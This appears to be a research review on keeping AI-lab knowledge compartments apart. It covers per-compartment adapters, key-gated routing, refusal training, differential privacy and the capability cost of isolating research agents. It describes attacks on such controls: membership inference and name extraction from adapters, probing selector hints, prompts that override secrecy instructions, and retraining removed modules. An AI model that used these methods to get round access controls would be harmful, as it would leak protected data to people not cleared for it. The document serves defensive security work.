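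Separate adapters protect secrets only if thieves cannot copy the adapter files and the component that chooses between adapters does not leak, and both conditions are harder to meet than they sound.

Model copies meet these conditions most easily. Each can run on its own servers, with no adapter to choose and nothing to share after the copies are made. Adapters usually share a server, so an attacker who controls that server may reach every adapter in its memory. The server's caches are also a risk, because the intermediate results they save from an ALPINE session are computed from ALPINE's data. *DOMBA* (2024) describes a separate language model for each access level as the basic approach to the problem.

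### Testing whether the right adapter answered

Jayaraman and colleagues published the most thorough study of separate adapters at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025. They call a model with this kind of access control a permissioned language model, or PermLLM. Their "security domain", a set of records that require the same credentials, is close to a compartment.

Their central definition concerns which weights the system uses. Let $S_u$ be the set of domains that user $u$ may access, and let $W_{S_u}$ be the weights that training on those domains changed. A response is relevant to $S_u$ if the model produces it using only $W_{S_u}$ and weights that belong to no domain. Access control is correct if every response to each user $u$ is relevant to $S_u$. They prove that separate adapters satisfy this definition, because training sends each domain's examples to its own adapter and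 the surrounding system sends each query only to adapters its user may use. The proof assumes that the system identifies users correctly, that users can't alter their own permissions, and that the base model is clean.

A proof about a design can't reveal a bug in the code, so Jayaraman and colleagues add an audit. The auditor can pose as any user and plays the following game:

1. The auditor logs in as a user with access to domains $S_u$, asks a question drawn from those domains, and records the response.
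2. The auditor logs in as a user with access to a different set, $S_v$, which has no domain in common with $S_u$, and asks the same question.
3. The auditor scores both responses for how much they reflect the data in question. If the scores differ by at least a threshold $\alpha$, the system passes.

They score responses in two ways. The first is the utility gap, the difference in answer quality between the right adapter and a wrong one. The second uses membership inference, a family of attacks that estimate whether a model trained on a given text, for instance by checking whether the model predicts the text unusually well. The auditor activates one domain's adapter and tries to tell that domain's training examples from another domain's. Success is measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen example from the active domain gets a higher score than one from another domain. It ranges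 from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

Jayaraman and colleagues ran the audit on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-0.1-7B with five datasets. With one active domain, AUC was between 0.93 and 1.00 on four of the datasets for every attack and both models, so an auditor could nearly always tell which adapter was running.

Users with access to two domains are harder to serve, and the study compares three methods. **Activate** turns on both adapters and averages their effects. **Merge** combines the two adapters' weights into a new adapter. **Union** trains a new adapter on both domains' data. The table shows the gap in exact-match accuracy for Llama when a user has access to two domains.

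| Dataset | Domains | Training examples | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | 3 | 2,936 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 3 | 360 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 4,089 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1 (Reuters articles) | 4 | 45,622 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Union has the largest accuracy gap between authorised and unauthorised users in every test, though it needs a new adapter for every combination of domains that users hold. Its gap on SimpleQA is three times Activate's, but all three methods exclude the forbidden adapters equally. Activate and Merge have smaller gaps because the two permitted adapters interfere with each other, which gives authorised users worse answers. For tests with a single active domain, Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that a gap above 0.2 is enough to infer that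 access control works. Merge would fail that test on SimpleQA, although it leaked nothing.

The same pattern is clearer in the fifth dataset, PubMedQA, which has 200,000 training examples drawn from medical articles. Jayaraman and colleagues divided these into ten artificial domains by grouping similar texts. All ten come from the same kind of source, so an adapter for one domain answers another domain's questions about as well as the right adapter does, and the utility gap is close to zero. Even so, the best membership inference attack, which compares the adapted model with the base model, reached an AUC of 1.00 with a single active domain.

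An AI lab's compartments may resemble PubMedQA more than SimpleQA, whose domains include art, sport and video games. ALPINE and SUMMIT both hold experiments on training language models, written by people with similar backgrounds. Either adapter would probably answer general questions about training well, so those questions wouldn't show an auditor whether information had leaked between compartments. A better test is to plant an invented fact in ALPINE's training data, such as a codename for an experiment that never took place, and ask about it in SUMMIT sessions. If a SUMMIT agent gives the codename, information has leaked from ALPINE.

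### What the audit leaves open

A high AUC confirms to the auditor that the correct adapter was active, but only because the adapter's behaviour carries a strong trace of its training data. A thief with ALPINE's adapter and a matching base model could use that trace to test guesses about the data. For example, if the thief suspected that the recipe used one of twenty learning-rate schedules, the adapter might well make the true one stand out. This would be harder than in the published tests, which used the exact training text, because the thief would have to guess the wording.

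The audit also didn't measure how easily someone could extract ALPINE's secrets from a session that legitimately uses ALPINE's adapter. That's a separate problem because the person asking is already cleared, but it becomes serious when an ALPINE agent's output goes to someone who isn't, for example in code that another team will read.

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) measures how much models memorise during fine-tuning. Shaaban and Elmahallawy fine-tuned five open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on court judgments and Yelp reviews, then tested whether an attacker could recover names from the training data. In one test, the attacker chose among 50 candidate names to fill a gap in a judgment, where blind guessing would succeed 2% of the time. With full access to the adapted model, the attacker was right between 23% and 66% of the time, depending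 on the model. Getting a model to produce the names unprompted was much harder, and the share of names recovered from the judgments ranged from none to about 9%.

Membership inference was weaker than in the PermLLM audit, with an AUC of 0.69 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the judgments. This makes sense because Shaaban and Elmahallawy compared judgments used in training with others from the same collection, while most of the PermLLM tests compared different subjects, which are easier to tell apart. For a lab, 0.69 is probably the better guide to whether an attacker could tell that ALPINE had run a particular experiment.

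Accuracy in the candidate test also depended on adapter size, rising from 20% with a rank-4 adapter to 35% with rank 16. A larger adapter can learn more of what the lab wants it to learn, but also more of the details the lab doesn't want it to retain.

These studies measured names and short facts, which a model probably learns far less reliably than an algorithmic insight such as a training trick. A name may appear in two documents, but a trick that works will turn up in plans, code comments, results and arguments about whether to use it, and reinforcement learning may reward it many times. The low recovery rates for names are therefore weak evidence that training tricks would be hard to recover.

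### Selecting adapters by topic and permission

A researcher who logs in to SUMMIT gets SUMMIT's adapter, so there is nothing to choose. Selection is needed when one person has several clearances, or when a compartment has built up dozens of adapters on different subjects.

Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (*AdapterSwap*, 2024) trained one adapter for each group of documents with the same access rules. When a query arrives, a small statistical model compares it with sample text from each group, ranks the adapters by relevance, and drops any that the user is not allowed to use. They tested this by treating 21 websites as access groups. They had each model complete documents from its training data and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

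| Base model | Perplexity with access | Perplexity without access |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 28.2 |

Without access, the system used the best adapter among those still permitted, so some of the increase may come from running an adapter trained on an unrelated website, not just from the missing knowledge. The selector picked the correct adapter only 69% to 81% of the time. As long as the permission check works, these mistakes reduce quality but not secrecy, because the check removes forbidden adapters regardless of the selector's choice.

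AdapterSwap also makes it manageable to remove data. If the lab must delete a document, it retrains only the adapter that was trained on it. In these experiments, an adapter had less than 0.1% as many weights as the base model.

*AC-LoRA* (Lazier, Dhar and colleagues, 2025), from Huawei, follows a similar plan. The system stores each adapter with numerical representations of that adapter's training documents. It finds permitted adapters whose documents resemble the query and, if there are several, combines their outputs in proportion to the similarity. On two datasets, this matched or beat the best existing ways of mixing adapters without training a selector.

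But the selector can itself leak secrets. AdapterSwap's selector is fitted to text from every access group, so under the labelling rule it carries all their labels. In *SEQR*, Fleshman and Van Durme (2025) rule out training a selector across protected groups in strict settings, because someone with access to it might extract information about the data. Their alternative, which needs no such training, computes how strongly each adapter's weights respond to the query and picks the adapter with the strongest response, after adjusting for adapters that respond strongly to everything. Each compartment can calculate this adjustment from its own data.

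The documentation for Huawei's *AC-LoRA* describes a more obvious, deliberate leak. When the most relevant adapter is off limits, the system hints to the user that better information may exist out of reach. In an ordinary company that's helpful, because the employee can ask for access. In a lab with secret compartments, a curious employee could learn roughly what ALPINE works on by asking about forty possible training methods and noting which ones produced the hint. At RAND's level 5, where Dr. Chen isn't even supposed to know who works in ALPINE, the system would have to respond exactly as it would if ALPINE didn't exist. The simplest way to do that is to discard forbidden adapters before comparing anything with the query.

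### Putting the lock inside the model

Shaaban and Elmahallawy's system, LOCKET, chooses an adapter based on a secret key, which is a single special token at the start of the prompt. A small network reads the model's internal state at that token and selects one adapter for the whole request. It selects an adapter trained on the private data if the key is valid, and one trained on a censored version of that data if the key is wrong or missing.

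Placing the key before the user's prompt prevents the prompt from changing which adapter the model uses. In these models, each token can be influenced only by the tokens before it, so nothing a user types after the key can affect the state that the network reads. Shaaban and Elmahallawy tried 3,922 test prompts, including attempts to manipulate the system, and every one went to the intended adapter. They also tried each of the 128,259 tokens in the vocabulary in the key's place, and only the key unlocked the private adapter.

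The experiment closest to separate compartments used three private adapters, each with its own key, trained on court judgments, Yelp reviews and emails from the energy company Enron. The table shows how often the attacker picked the right name from a list.

| Names from | Matching key (%) | Another collection's key (%) | Wrong key or no key (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgments | 29.4 | 7.7–10.4 | 11.7 |
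| Yelp reviews | 28.9 | 6.7–6.9 | 5.1 |
| Enron emails | 40.6 | 3.9–8.0 | 6.1 |

The middle column is the most informative. The Yelp adapter never saw the court judgments, so its 7.7% reflects general knowledge and clues in the surrounding sentence. An attacker with the wrong key therefore does about as well as one questioning a model that was never trained on the secret. Isolation by construction should produce this result, and it did so in running code, though with a 1-billion-parameter model.

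Generating more texts didn't help an attacker without the right key much either. As the number of generated texts increased from 500 to 15,000, the number of private strings recovered grew from 3 to 46 with the key but never exceeded 3 without it.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy acknowledge that anyone who steals a valid key can use the private adapter until the lab revokes the key, that the design does not cover authorised insiders, and that the small selecting network is a single point of failure. Research agents also write prompts for one another and save long logs of what they did, so a key placed in a prompt could easily end up in a log. A gateway that checks logins outside the model avoids this, and most labs already have one. LOCKET would make more sense as an additional check behind that gateway.

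Storing ALPINE's lessons in an adapter also concentrates them in a small file that is far easier to steal than the full model weights. A deployment with two adapters adds about 66 megabytes of files. An adapter for a frontier model would be larger, but still far smaller than the full weights.

### Can a shared model withhold what it knows?

A single model that has learned from all eight compartments must give ALPINE's knowledge to ALPINE's staff and withhold it from everyone else. The simplest method is to put that rule in the prompt. Jayaraman and colleagues tested a version of this as a baseline. They trained one adapter on all domains, beginning each example with a label such as "use domain 1", and used the same labels when asking questions. The method failed because the model answered from any domain, whatever the label. Membership inference scored between 0.50 and 0.59, close to guessing,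 and the utility gap was near zero.

They say the model learned to ignore the labels because these differed by only a word or two, and they acknowledge that a different prompt might do better. A modern model carefully instructed to keep ALPINE's recipes secret would surely refuse some requests that this baseline answered. But people have repeatedly found prompts that override such instructions, and an insider in a lab has plenty of time to look for one.

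Training the model to refuse is more promising. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) trained models to answer or refuse according to the user's role in an organisation, and reports high accuracy overall. Models that wrote their own answers were about 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than separate classifiers, and they erred mostly by refusing people who should have had access. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) trains a model to work through the user's permissions before it answers, on the grounds that language models otherwise use whatever information they have, regardless of who may see it. Khan's *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* goes further by scrambling the model's internal state unless the user supplies a key.

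Other methods do not change how the model is trained. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* adjusts the model's internal activity during a session to steer it away from content beyond the user's permissions. A lab could therefore add this method to a shared model it already runs.

All these methods are better than nothing, and a lab that has already consolidated should use them, but they have two serious weaknesses. The first is that the knowledge remains in the model. Roland and colleagues note that refusal training and output filters leave the underlying ability intact, where determined users can often reach it. Unlearning tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, but further training on a few examples can quickly bring it back.

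High accuracy is also less comforting when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a hundred attempts succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025), from Microsoft, calls prompt sanitisation, output filtering and privacy-preserving training "fundamentally probabilistic". It argues that a system should train on, retrieve or generate only content that everyone in the conversation is authorised to see. It also concedes that access lists change and contain mistakes. Isolation by construction enforces whatever list it is given, so a contractor who has left keeps access if their name is still on the list.

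The other weakness, which matters more for research than for office chatbots, is that refusals control only what the model tells people, and a research agent can also reveal secrets through its choices. Suppose a shared model has learned from ALPINE that a certain optimiser setting works best at large scale, and it uses that setting when a SUMMIT researcher asks for a training script. ALPINE's result is now in SUMMIT's code, even though nobody asked for a secret and the model had nothing to refuse. To prevent this, the model would have to do worse work than it could, in every session, wherever ALPINE's knowledge would help, and the lab would lose much of the benefit of sharing.

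Roland and colleagues propose a compromise between these positions. Their method, GRAM, builds removable modules into a model from the start of training and sends most of what the model learns about a sensitive subject into the matching module. Engineers can then serve the same model with or without that module. The researchers tested GRAM on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. With a module removed, the missing ability was about as hard to retrain as in a model that had never seen the data, and much harder than in one that had undergone unlearning.

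That result is far stronger than refusal training can offer, but the design doesn't guarantee isolation, because half of the experiment's training batches on sensitive subjects also updated the shared weights. Those weights therefore carry every label, and a lab would have to rely on tests like these to justify releasing them. The retraining attack used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-resourced attacker to recover more.

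### Differential privacy and the size of a secret

Differential privacy is the one way of withholding that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let $M$ be a randomised training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in a single record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set of possible results $O$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

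With small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the trained model would be much the same whether or not any particular record was in the data, so nobody can learn much about that record from the model. Engineers usually achieve this by limiting how far each example can move the weights and adding random noise to each update.

Training with differential privacy can protect individual records very well. When Shaaban and Elmahallawy used it to train LOCKET's fallback adapter, membership inference attacks scored an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing. Censoring names alone left the AUC at 0.63. They set $\varepsilon$ to about 8, which formally allows a single record to make some results about 3,000 times more likely. The attacks did much worse than that guarantee permits, though better attacks might narrow the gap.

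Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about any one record, but an algorithmic insight usually appears in more than one. Ignoring $\delta$, the limit for a group of $k$ records weakens from $e^{\varepsilon}$ to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, one experiment log can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most about 2.7. If forty logs show that the same trick works, the limit is $e^{40}$, which is more than $10^{17}$ and gives no meaningful protection. Better engineering won't fix this, because differential privacy is designed to let people learn what many records have in common while each record stays private. In this example, the secret is the trick that forty of ALPINE's logs have in common.

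A lab could define "record" as a whole compartment. The guarantee would then cover ALPINE's insights, but only because the model would learn almost nothing from ALPINE, leaving little reason to include its data. Jayaraman and colleagues reject differential privacy for access control more generally, because it only limits probabilities, while a system must either enforce access or not.

Adding noise during training is still useful with separate adapters. Romijnders, Laskaridis and colleagues combine the two in a system called NOESIS, since models made of separate parts can also reveal their training data. In a lab, the combination would be useful for protecting one-off details, such as a password in a log or a customer's name. Noise in ALPINE's training could keep those details out of its adapter while leaving the recipes that its staff need.

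### Permissions on notes

With memory shards, everything worth protecting is in text. Jayaraman and colleagues extend their definition to this case by calling a response relevant if the retriever, which finds text for the model, draws only on domains that the user may access. Ordinary file permissions can enforce this, and an administrator can check the result by reading what the harness put into the context.

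Written notes can be deleted directly, as the earlier example of the synthetic-code note showed, and corrected directly too. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems in companies, requires stored memory to be attributable, versioned, correctable and auditable, and to expire. A lab can meet all of these requirements with a folder of text files and decent software. Correcting an adapter means retraining it, and it's not clear that anyone can attribute a particular habit to a particular log.

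Retrieval needs the same care as adapter selection. Many search systems rank results partly by how rare a word is across the whole collection. If all eight compartments share an index, ALPINE files may change the ranking a SUMMIT user sees when searching for a suspected codeword, even though the search never displays those files. A separate index for each compartment removes the problem, and text indexes need so few resources that there is little reason to share one.

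The greater danger is in what agents write. Suppose an agent working for someone cleared for both ALPINE and SUMMIT reads an ALPINE note, uses the idea in a SUMMIT task, and then saves what it learned to SUMMIT's shard. The secret has moved between compartments even though every read was authorised. The labelling rule prevents this if the harness applies it to sessions, so that whatever an agent writes carries the labels of everything it read, and SUMMIT's shard accepts only notes labelled SUMMIT alone. An agent that needs to share something across compartments must then send a sanitised summary through a reviewer. The same rule must apply to training logs, or SUMMIT's adapter will be trained on the secret.

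One clear disadvantage of notes is that a thief who copies ALPINE's shard can read it, while a thief who copies ALPINE's adapter needs the base model and time, and may recover only fragments. Encryption narrows the difference while the files are in storage, but the harness has to decrypt a note before the model can use it. A lab that expects its servers to be broken into might reasonably keep its best recipes out of every agent's notes and weights, and let the few people who need them look them up.

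## How much capability is lost when compartments do not share what they learn?

Separation protects ALPINE's secrets, but it also stops ALPINE's agents from learning useful lessons from other compartments. If they never hear of SUMMIT's discovery that too much synthetic code makes training runs fail, the laboratory can lose in three ways.

ALPINE's agents have less to learn from because their notes and training data cover only ALPINE's own sessions. They may also repeat work, taking a week to diagnose a failure that SUMMIT has already diagnosed. The lab may miss useful combinations of ideas too. For example, one of ALPINE's learning-rate schedules might make 40% synthetic code safe, but no agent knows about both the schedule and the failure. Eight compartments form 28 pairs, and an agent confined to one compartment can't combine ideas across any of them.

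### How the loss depends on transfer

The following illustration uses assumed numbers, not measurements. Suppose each of the eight compartments has gathered the same amount of experience, $n$, and a unit of another compartment's experience is worth a fraction $t$ of a unit of its own. If the lab shares everything, each compartment has effective experience

$$E = n(1 + 7t).$$

Suppose also that an agent's reducible error, the part that more experience could remove, is proportional to $E^{-0.3}$. Isolation cuts $E$ to $n$, so it multiplies the reducible error by $(1+7t)^{0.3}$.

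| Value of $t$ | What it means | Effect of isolation on reducible error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another compartment's experience is as good as one's own | Multiplies it by 1.87 |
| 0.1 | Ten outside lessons are worth one of one's own | Multiplies it by 1.17 |
| 0 | Outside lessons are useless | None |
| −0.05 | Outside lessons mislead slightly more than they help | Multiplies it by 0.88 |

Depending on transfer, isolation could nearly double the reducible error, leave it unchanged, or lower it. If error falls only as $E^{-0.1}$, isolation at $t = 1$ multiplies the reducible error by 1.23 instead of 1.87.

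Small compartments lose the most from isolation. If a new compartment has a tenth as much experience as each of the others, the other seven together have 70 times its experience. Even with $t = 0.1$, sharing then multiplies its effective experience by eight, so it loses the full factor of 1.87 when isolated. As a lab divides its work into narrower compartments, each one becomes more like this small compartment.

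$t$ varies from lesson to lesson. Checking a data file for duplicates before a long run is good practice in all eight compartments. The 30% limit on synthetic code matters to anyone who trains models, but probably not to the team that speeds up finished ones. A workaround for a bug in SUMMIT's data loader helps nobody else. The formula also leaves out repeated work and missed combinations, which need separate evidence.

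### Research agents that work alone

No published experiment appears to measure what AI research agents lose when a lab divides them into compartments. The closest experiments compare how several agents working on the same research problem perform with and without sharing their findings.

*AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that improve a program for training a language model. In one test, six agents worked without seeing one another's results. Their best model reached 0.9833 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error, against 0.9777 for the full team. The comparison is imperfect because the isolated agents completed only 50 distinct experiments, while the full team completed 71. Five of the six isolated agents found the same first improvement, halving the batch size, within their first two experiments. Such duplicates used roughly a third of the budget. The agents that got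 further ended up with incompatible programs, so nobody could combine their gains.

Sharing can matter much more than that. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), a team of ten agents with a common forum averaged 79.0 on a task that involved classifying the nodes of a graph. The best of ten independent agents scored 69.1 in the same amount of time. This comparison favors the independent agents, since it counts only their best result. Teams also did better on seven of the other eleven tasks. In most forum posts, an agent reported what it had tried and the score it got, so much of the benefit may have come from short messages.

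Other results are more mixed. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), groups of four agents tried to make GPU programs run faster. Sharing experience beat independent work in five of seven comparisons, but on one program it made the result worse. Agents that also had specialised roles beat independent work in all seven, by between 1.9% and 27.5%. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), agents that could communicate outperformed independent ones by 13% on one problem, at the same cost, but did slightly worse on another.

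An older experiment found a small gain from sharing. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) describes a preprint server where automated laboratories could post papers for one another. Three labs that shared papers averaged 78.7% on a set of mathematics problems, against 77.4% for three separate runs. Access to any earlier work made a larger difference. A lab that could read its own previous papers reached 78.2%, while one with no access to earlier papers stalled at about 74%. A compartment with its own memory would keep that larger gain.

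The best record of how ideas combine is in *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which four agents had 104 hours to turn a raw 4-billion-parameter model into a capable assistant. Agent 3 noticed that its model often repeated itself endlessly on the tests, where it always had to choose the most likely next word. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, because the practice answers were generated with some randomness and rarely looped. So the agent generated a quarter of them by always choosing the most likely word, as in the tests. With this change and a rebuilt set of practice problems, the model's score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. All four agents were using the method within six hours of its first use.

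The agents also fetched each other's models and averaged their weights. In the final model's lineage, the best version trained by one agent scored 61.7, and combinations of several agents' models reached 65.5. After hour 21, every new record involved training by more than one agent.

Zhou and colleagues didn't run the campaign without sharing, so the 3.8-point difference doesn't measure how much capability is lost through isolation. The 61.7 model already used Agent 3's method, so a truly isolated agent might have done worse. But the combined models came later and had more computing time, which could explain part of the difference.

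Their record also undermines one argument for isolation, that separate teams will explore a wider range of ideas. The four agents didn't begin exchanging notes and models until hour 15.8, but within the first hour all four had chosen the same public dataset as their main training material. They were copies of one model and had the same tendencies. Compartments that start from one base model would probably also make similar choices, and so repeat each other's work more often than human teams with different training.

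But sharing doesn't automatically prevent repeated work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents with shared notes that built the same two features twice within 13 minutes. One had read the notes only at the start of its session, before the other had posted anything. A lab that opens its compartments to stop duplication would need to share plans as well as results, and plans may be among its most sensitive information.

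All these experiments probably overstate how much experience a compartment loses, because their agents worked on the same problem and could use almost everything the others learned. ALPINE and SUMMIT work on different problems, but they share a lot of groundwork, such as running small test models and diagnosing unstable training, and that is where repeated work is most likely. However, the experiments lasted only hours or days, and missed combinations may do more harm over months as each compartment builds on discoveries the others don't have.

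### How far lessons carry

Two experiments tested whether one AI system can use another's lessons, and both found that it can when the two systems do the same kind of work.

*EpiCon* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) introduces a bank of written lessons and image excerpts that different agent systems can read and extend. It tests the bank with two harnesses, Codex and DeepSeek-Harness, on eleven benchmarks involving documents, charts, diagrams and maps, keeping the underlying models' weights fixed. In the main test, one harness built a bank from 1,000 practice questions, and the other then used and extended it with 1,000 different questions. The first harness answered the test questions with the original bank and again with the extended one.

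The other system's contribution raised Codex's average from 53.5 to 55.7 and DeepSeek-Harness's from 53.4 to 56.6, gains of 2.1 and 3.2 points before rounding. No comparison had a harness extend its own bank with the second set, so part of the gain may come from having twice as many practice questions. Extra experience is still much of what a compartment gains from sharing.

Codex's gain is less impressive than it looks because more than half of it came from one document benchmark, where the score rose from 66.1 to 80.3. Codex had scored 79.5 on that benchmark with no memory, so its own bank had lowered the score and the extended bank mostly reversed that drop. On the other ten benchmarks, its scores rose by an average of about 0.9 points. On another document benchmark, Codex fell from 63.4 to 58.9 after the weaker system had extended its bank. DeepSeek-Harness's gain was spread more widely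 across the benchmarks.

A separate test from the same work gives a better idea of $t$. DeepSeek-Harness averaged 50.4 with no memory, 53.4 with its own memory bank, and 54.6 with one built by Codex. When Codex ran on a different model, Gemma, it averaged 44.0 with no memory, 48.2 with its own bank, and 47.2 with a bank built using the first model. Borrowed experience helped about as much as a system's own, which puts $t$ near 1, but these systems had practised on the same benchmarks.

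In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) ran a harder test of exchange between models. They work for The Memory Company and were testing its product, Spark, a shared store of lessons. An agent handled 97 simulated banking requests, four times each, and could search about 700 policy documents. After a failure, it received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a "when this happens, do that" rule for next time. The researchers then froze each model's store and gave it to the other model.

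| Model | Success with no memory (%) | While building its own store (%) | With the other model's finished store (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4 | 17.0 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8 | 39.7 | 31.4 |

Even the stronger model gained from the weaker one's lessons, because the two had solved different requests. The middle column understates how much a model's own store helps, since each store started empty and filled during the run. By the fourth attempt, Mistral Large succeeded on 24% of requests with its own store.

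The borrowed rules came from the same 97 requests that the receiving model then attempted, so the table measures transfer in the easiest case. The first attempts are more informative about compartments. The agent attempted every request once before retrying any, so by the later requests it already had lessons from most of the earlier ones. Those lessons hardly helped. On first attempts, Mistral Large solved 9 requests with memory and 6 without, and Sonnet solved 26 with memory and 22 without. Tablan and colleagues treat the scores with and without memory as equal and suggest that each request depends on its own decisive rule. If so, $t$ was close to 1 between models on the same request and close to 0 between different requests.

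Research tasks probably have more in common than banking requests do. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested this with five agents on sequences of three to five related machine-learning tasks, most of which had a half-hour limit. They compared a version where the agent kept its conversation, code and results from earlier tasks with one where it started each task afresh.

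Experience made all five agents faster. A quarter of the way through a task, agents with experience scored an average of 24 points higher on a 100-point scale than the same agents without it. By the deadline, the average gap had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only Sonnet 4.6 finished clearly better, by 7.6 points, while the changes for the other four ranged from −0.9 to +0.4. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which did best without experience, both finished slightly worse with it. Within half an hour, a strong agent can apparently work out on its own most of what it would have learned from earlier tasks.

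For a lab, this suggests that isolation may delay results more than it worsens them, provided that agents have room to make mistakes. An agent that can run dozens of small experiments will recover from a bad start, but one that designs a six-week training run gets a single attempt, so the early lead might decide the outcome. Qin and colleagues didn't test anything that slow. They also compared an agent that remembers its own work with one that remembers nothing. An isolated compartment would still have its own history, so the further gain from learning what the other seven compartments know would probably be smaller.

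One of their side experiments is relevant to what a lab should share. Agents started each energy-forecasting task afresh but received cards on which agents had summarised earlier experiments. Some got cards from the same series of tasks, and others from an unrelated series. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated cards improved final results about as much as the relevant ones. The cards may have helped because they gave general advice on running experiments, or because any advice made the agents more careful. It's hard to tell from a single series of tasks.

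*AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) deliberately varies how tasks are related. Some of its task sequences contain solutions, evidence or procedures that later tasks can reuse, while others don't guarantee this. According to *Agent Plasticity* (2026), the framework measures how well agents learn, how stably they reuse experience, and whether the gains generalise. The reusable sequences clearly separated good memory designs from bad ones across coding, research and language tasks. On sequences without guaranteed reuse and on new tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made agents worse. This fits the banking results, since a store of lessons is valuable when later work has the same parts as earlier work.

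A lab could estimate its own $t$ without waiting for better studies. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) measures the gain on the first instance of a new kind of task, which can come only from earlier kinds, separately from the gain that follows as feedback on the new kind arrives. A lab could do the same for pairs of compartments, for example by giving a SUMMIT agent its first few tasks with and without another compartment's notes and comparing the scores. The tests would have to run in a secure setting because their results would carry both compartments' labels. A dozen tasks per pair might be enough to find the pairs where sharing matters.

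### When shared lessons do harm

*Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that sharing can hurt. An agent whose weights never changed repaired nine kinds of faulty programs, including some with mistakes at the boundaries of a range and others that put items in the wrong order. After each batch, a model wrote a short instruction based on the feedback, and a series of tests determined whether it was kept.

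In the first experiment, the agent learned a rule for boundary problems that raised its scores on them by 0.398 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the agent applied the rule to everything, and its scores fell by 0.461 on programs that handled missing values and by 0.234 on rotation problems. Cheng and colleagues then used the saved outputs to calculate how the agent would have scored if it had received the rule only for boundary problems.

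| Where the agent used the learned rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| On every kind of problem | 0.713 |
| Nowhere (no learning) | 0.775 |
| Only on boundary problems | 0.816 |

The instruction and the repaired programs were the same in each case, so the difference comes entirely from where the agent used the rule. In 27 further runs with the problems in varied orders, the agent averaged 0.848 with the separate memories and 0.785 with a single shared memory, which was no better than the 0.793 it averaged with no learning.

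This is evidence for matching lessons to tasks, which a lab can do without isolating its compartments from each other. The agent had room for only one instruction of 360 characters, and the shared design supplied it whether or not it was relevant. When Cheng and colleagues let the agent choose from a shared store by similarity of wording, its score came within 0.026 of the score with separate memories. With a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, every arrangement scored between 0.909 and 0.916. That model was already good at the repairs and accepted only one or two new instructions, so it had little to gain or lose. A frontier model that reads ten notes and ignores the eight irrelevant ones should lose much less performance from sharing than the agent in the first experiment did.

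But a growing store creates a similar problem even for a capable reader. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a harness can retrieve only a limited number of notes at a time, so duplicate and conflicting entries crowd out useful ones. If ALPINE searches a store of all eight compartments' notes, the top match for "loss spike" may come from a research prototype that has little in common with ALPINE's runs.

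Separate memory is most likely to outperform shared memory when compartments have problems that look alike but need different answers. A learning rate that works for a small prototype may ruin a large run, and an agent could easily mistake one team's result for general advice. Separation also works well when a compartment already has plenty of its own experience, or when nobody checks what goes into the common store. The case for sharing is strongest for a small compartment whose work resembles its neighbours'.

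The risk is harder to manage when lessons are stored in weights. A harness can restrict a note to one kind of task, and the agent that reads the note can see where it came from. A model that learned a habit from prototype work may apply it to ALPINE's runs with nothing to show where the habit came from. A shared model would also have to learn the limits of each lesson, which requires training examples where the lesson fails.

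### Do adapters learn less than full fine-tuning?

A lab that uses adapters may also lose capability because an adapter's low rank may keep it from absorbing everything in its own compartment's records. This loss is separate from the loss caused by isolation. A full model copy avoids the rank limit but is just as isolated, while a single adapter trained on all eight compartments' records would remove the isolation but still have the limit.

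The early evidence was unfavourable to adapters. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning of Llama 2 models on programming and mathematics, using both question-and-answer examples and billions of tokens of ordinary text. At the usual low ranks, LoRA learned substantially less. The weight changes from full fine-tuning had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. But LoRA did less damage to abilities outside the subject being taught.

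Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab reached a more favourable conclusion in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). They found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if engineers added it to every layer and chose a suitable learning rate, about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Engineers had often put adapters only in the attention layers, which did worse. LoRA fell behind when a dataset held more information than the adapter could store.

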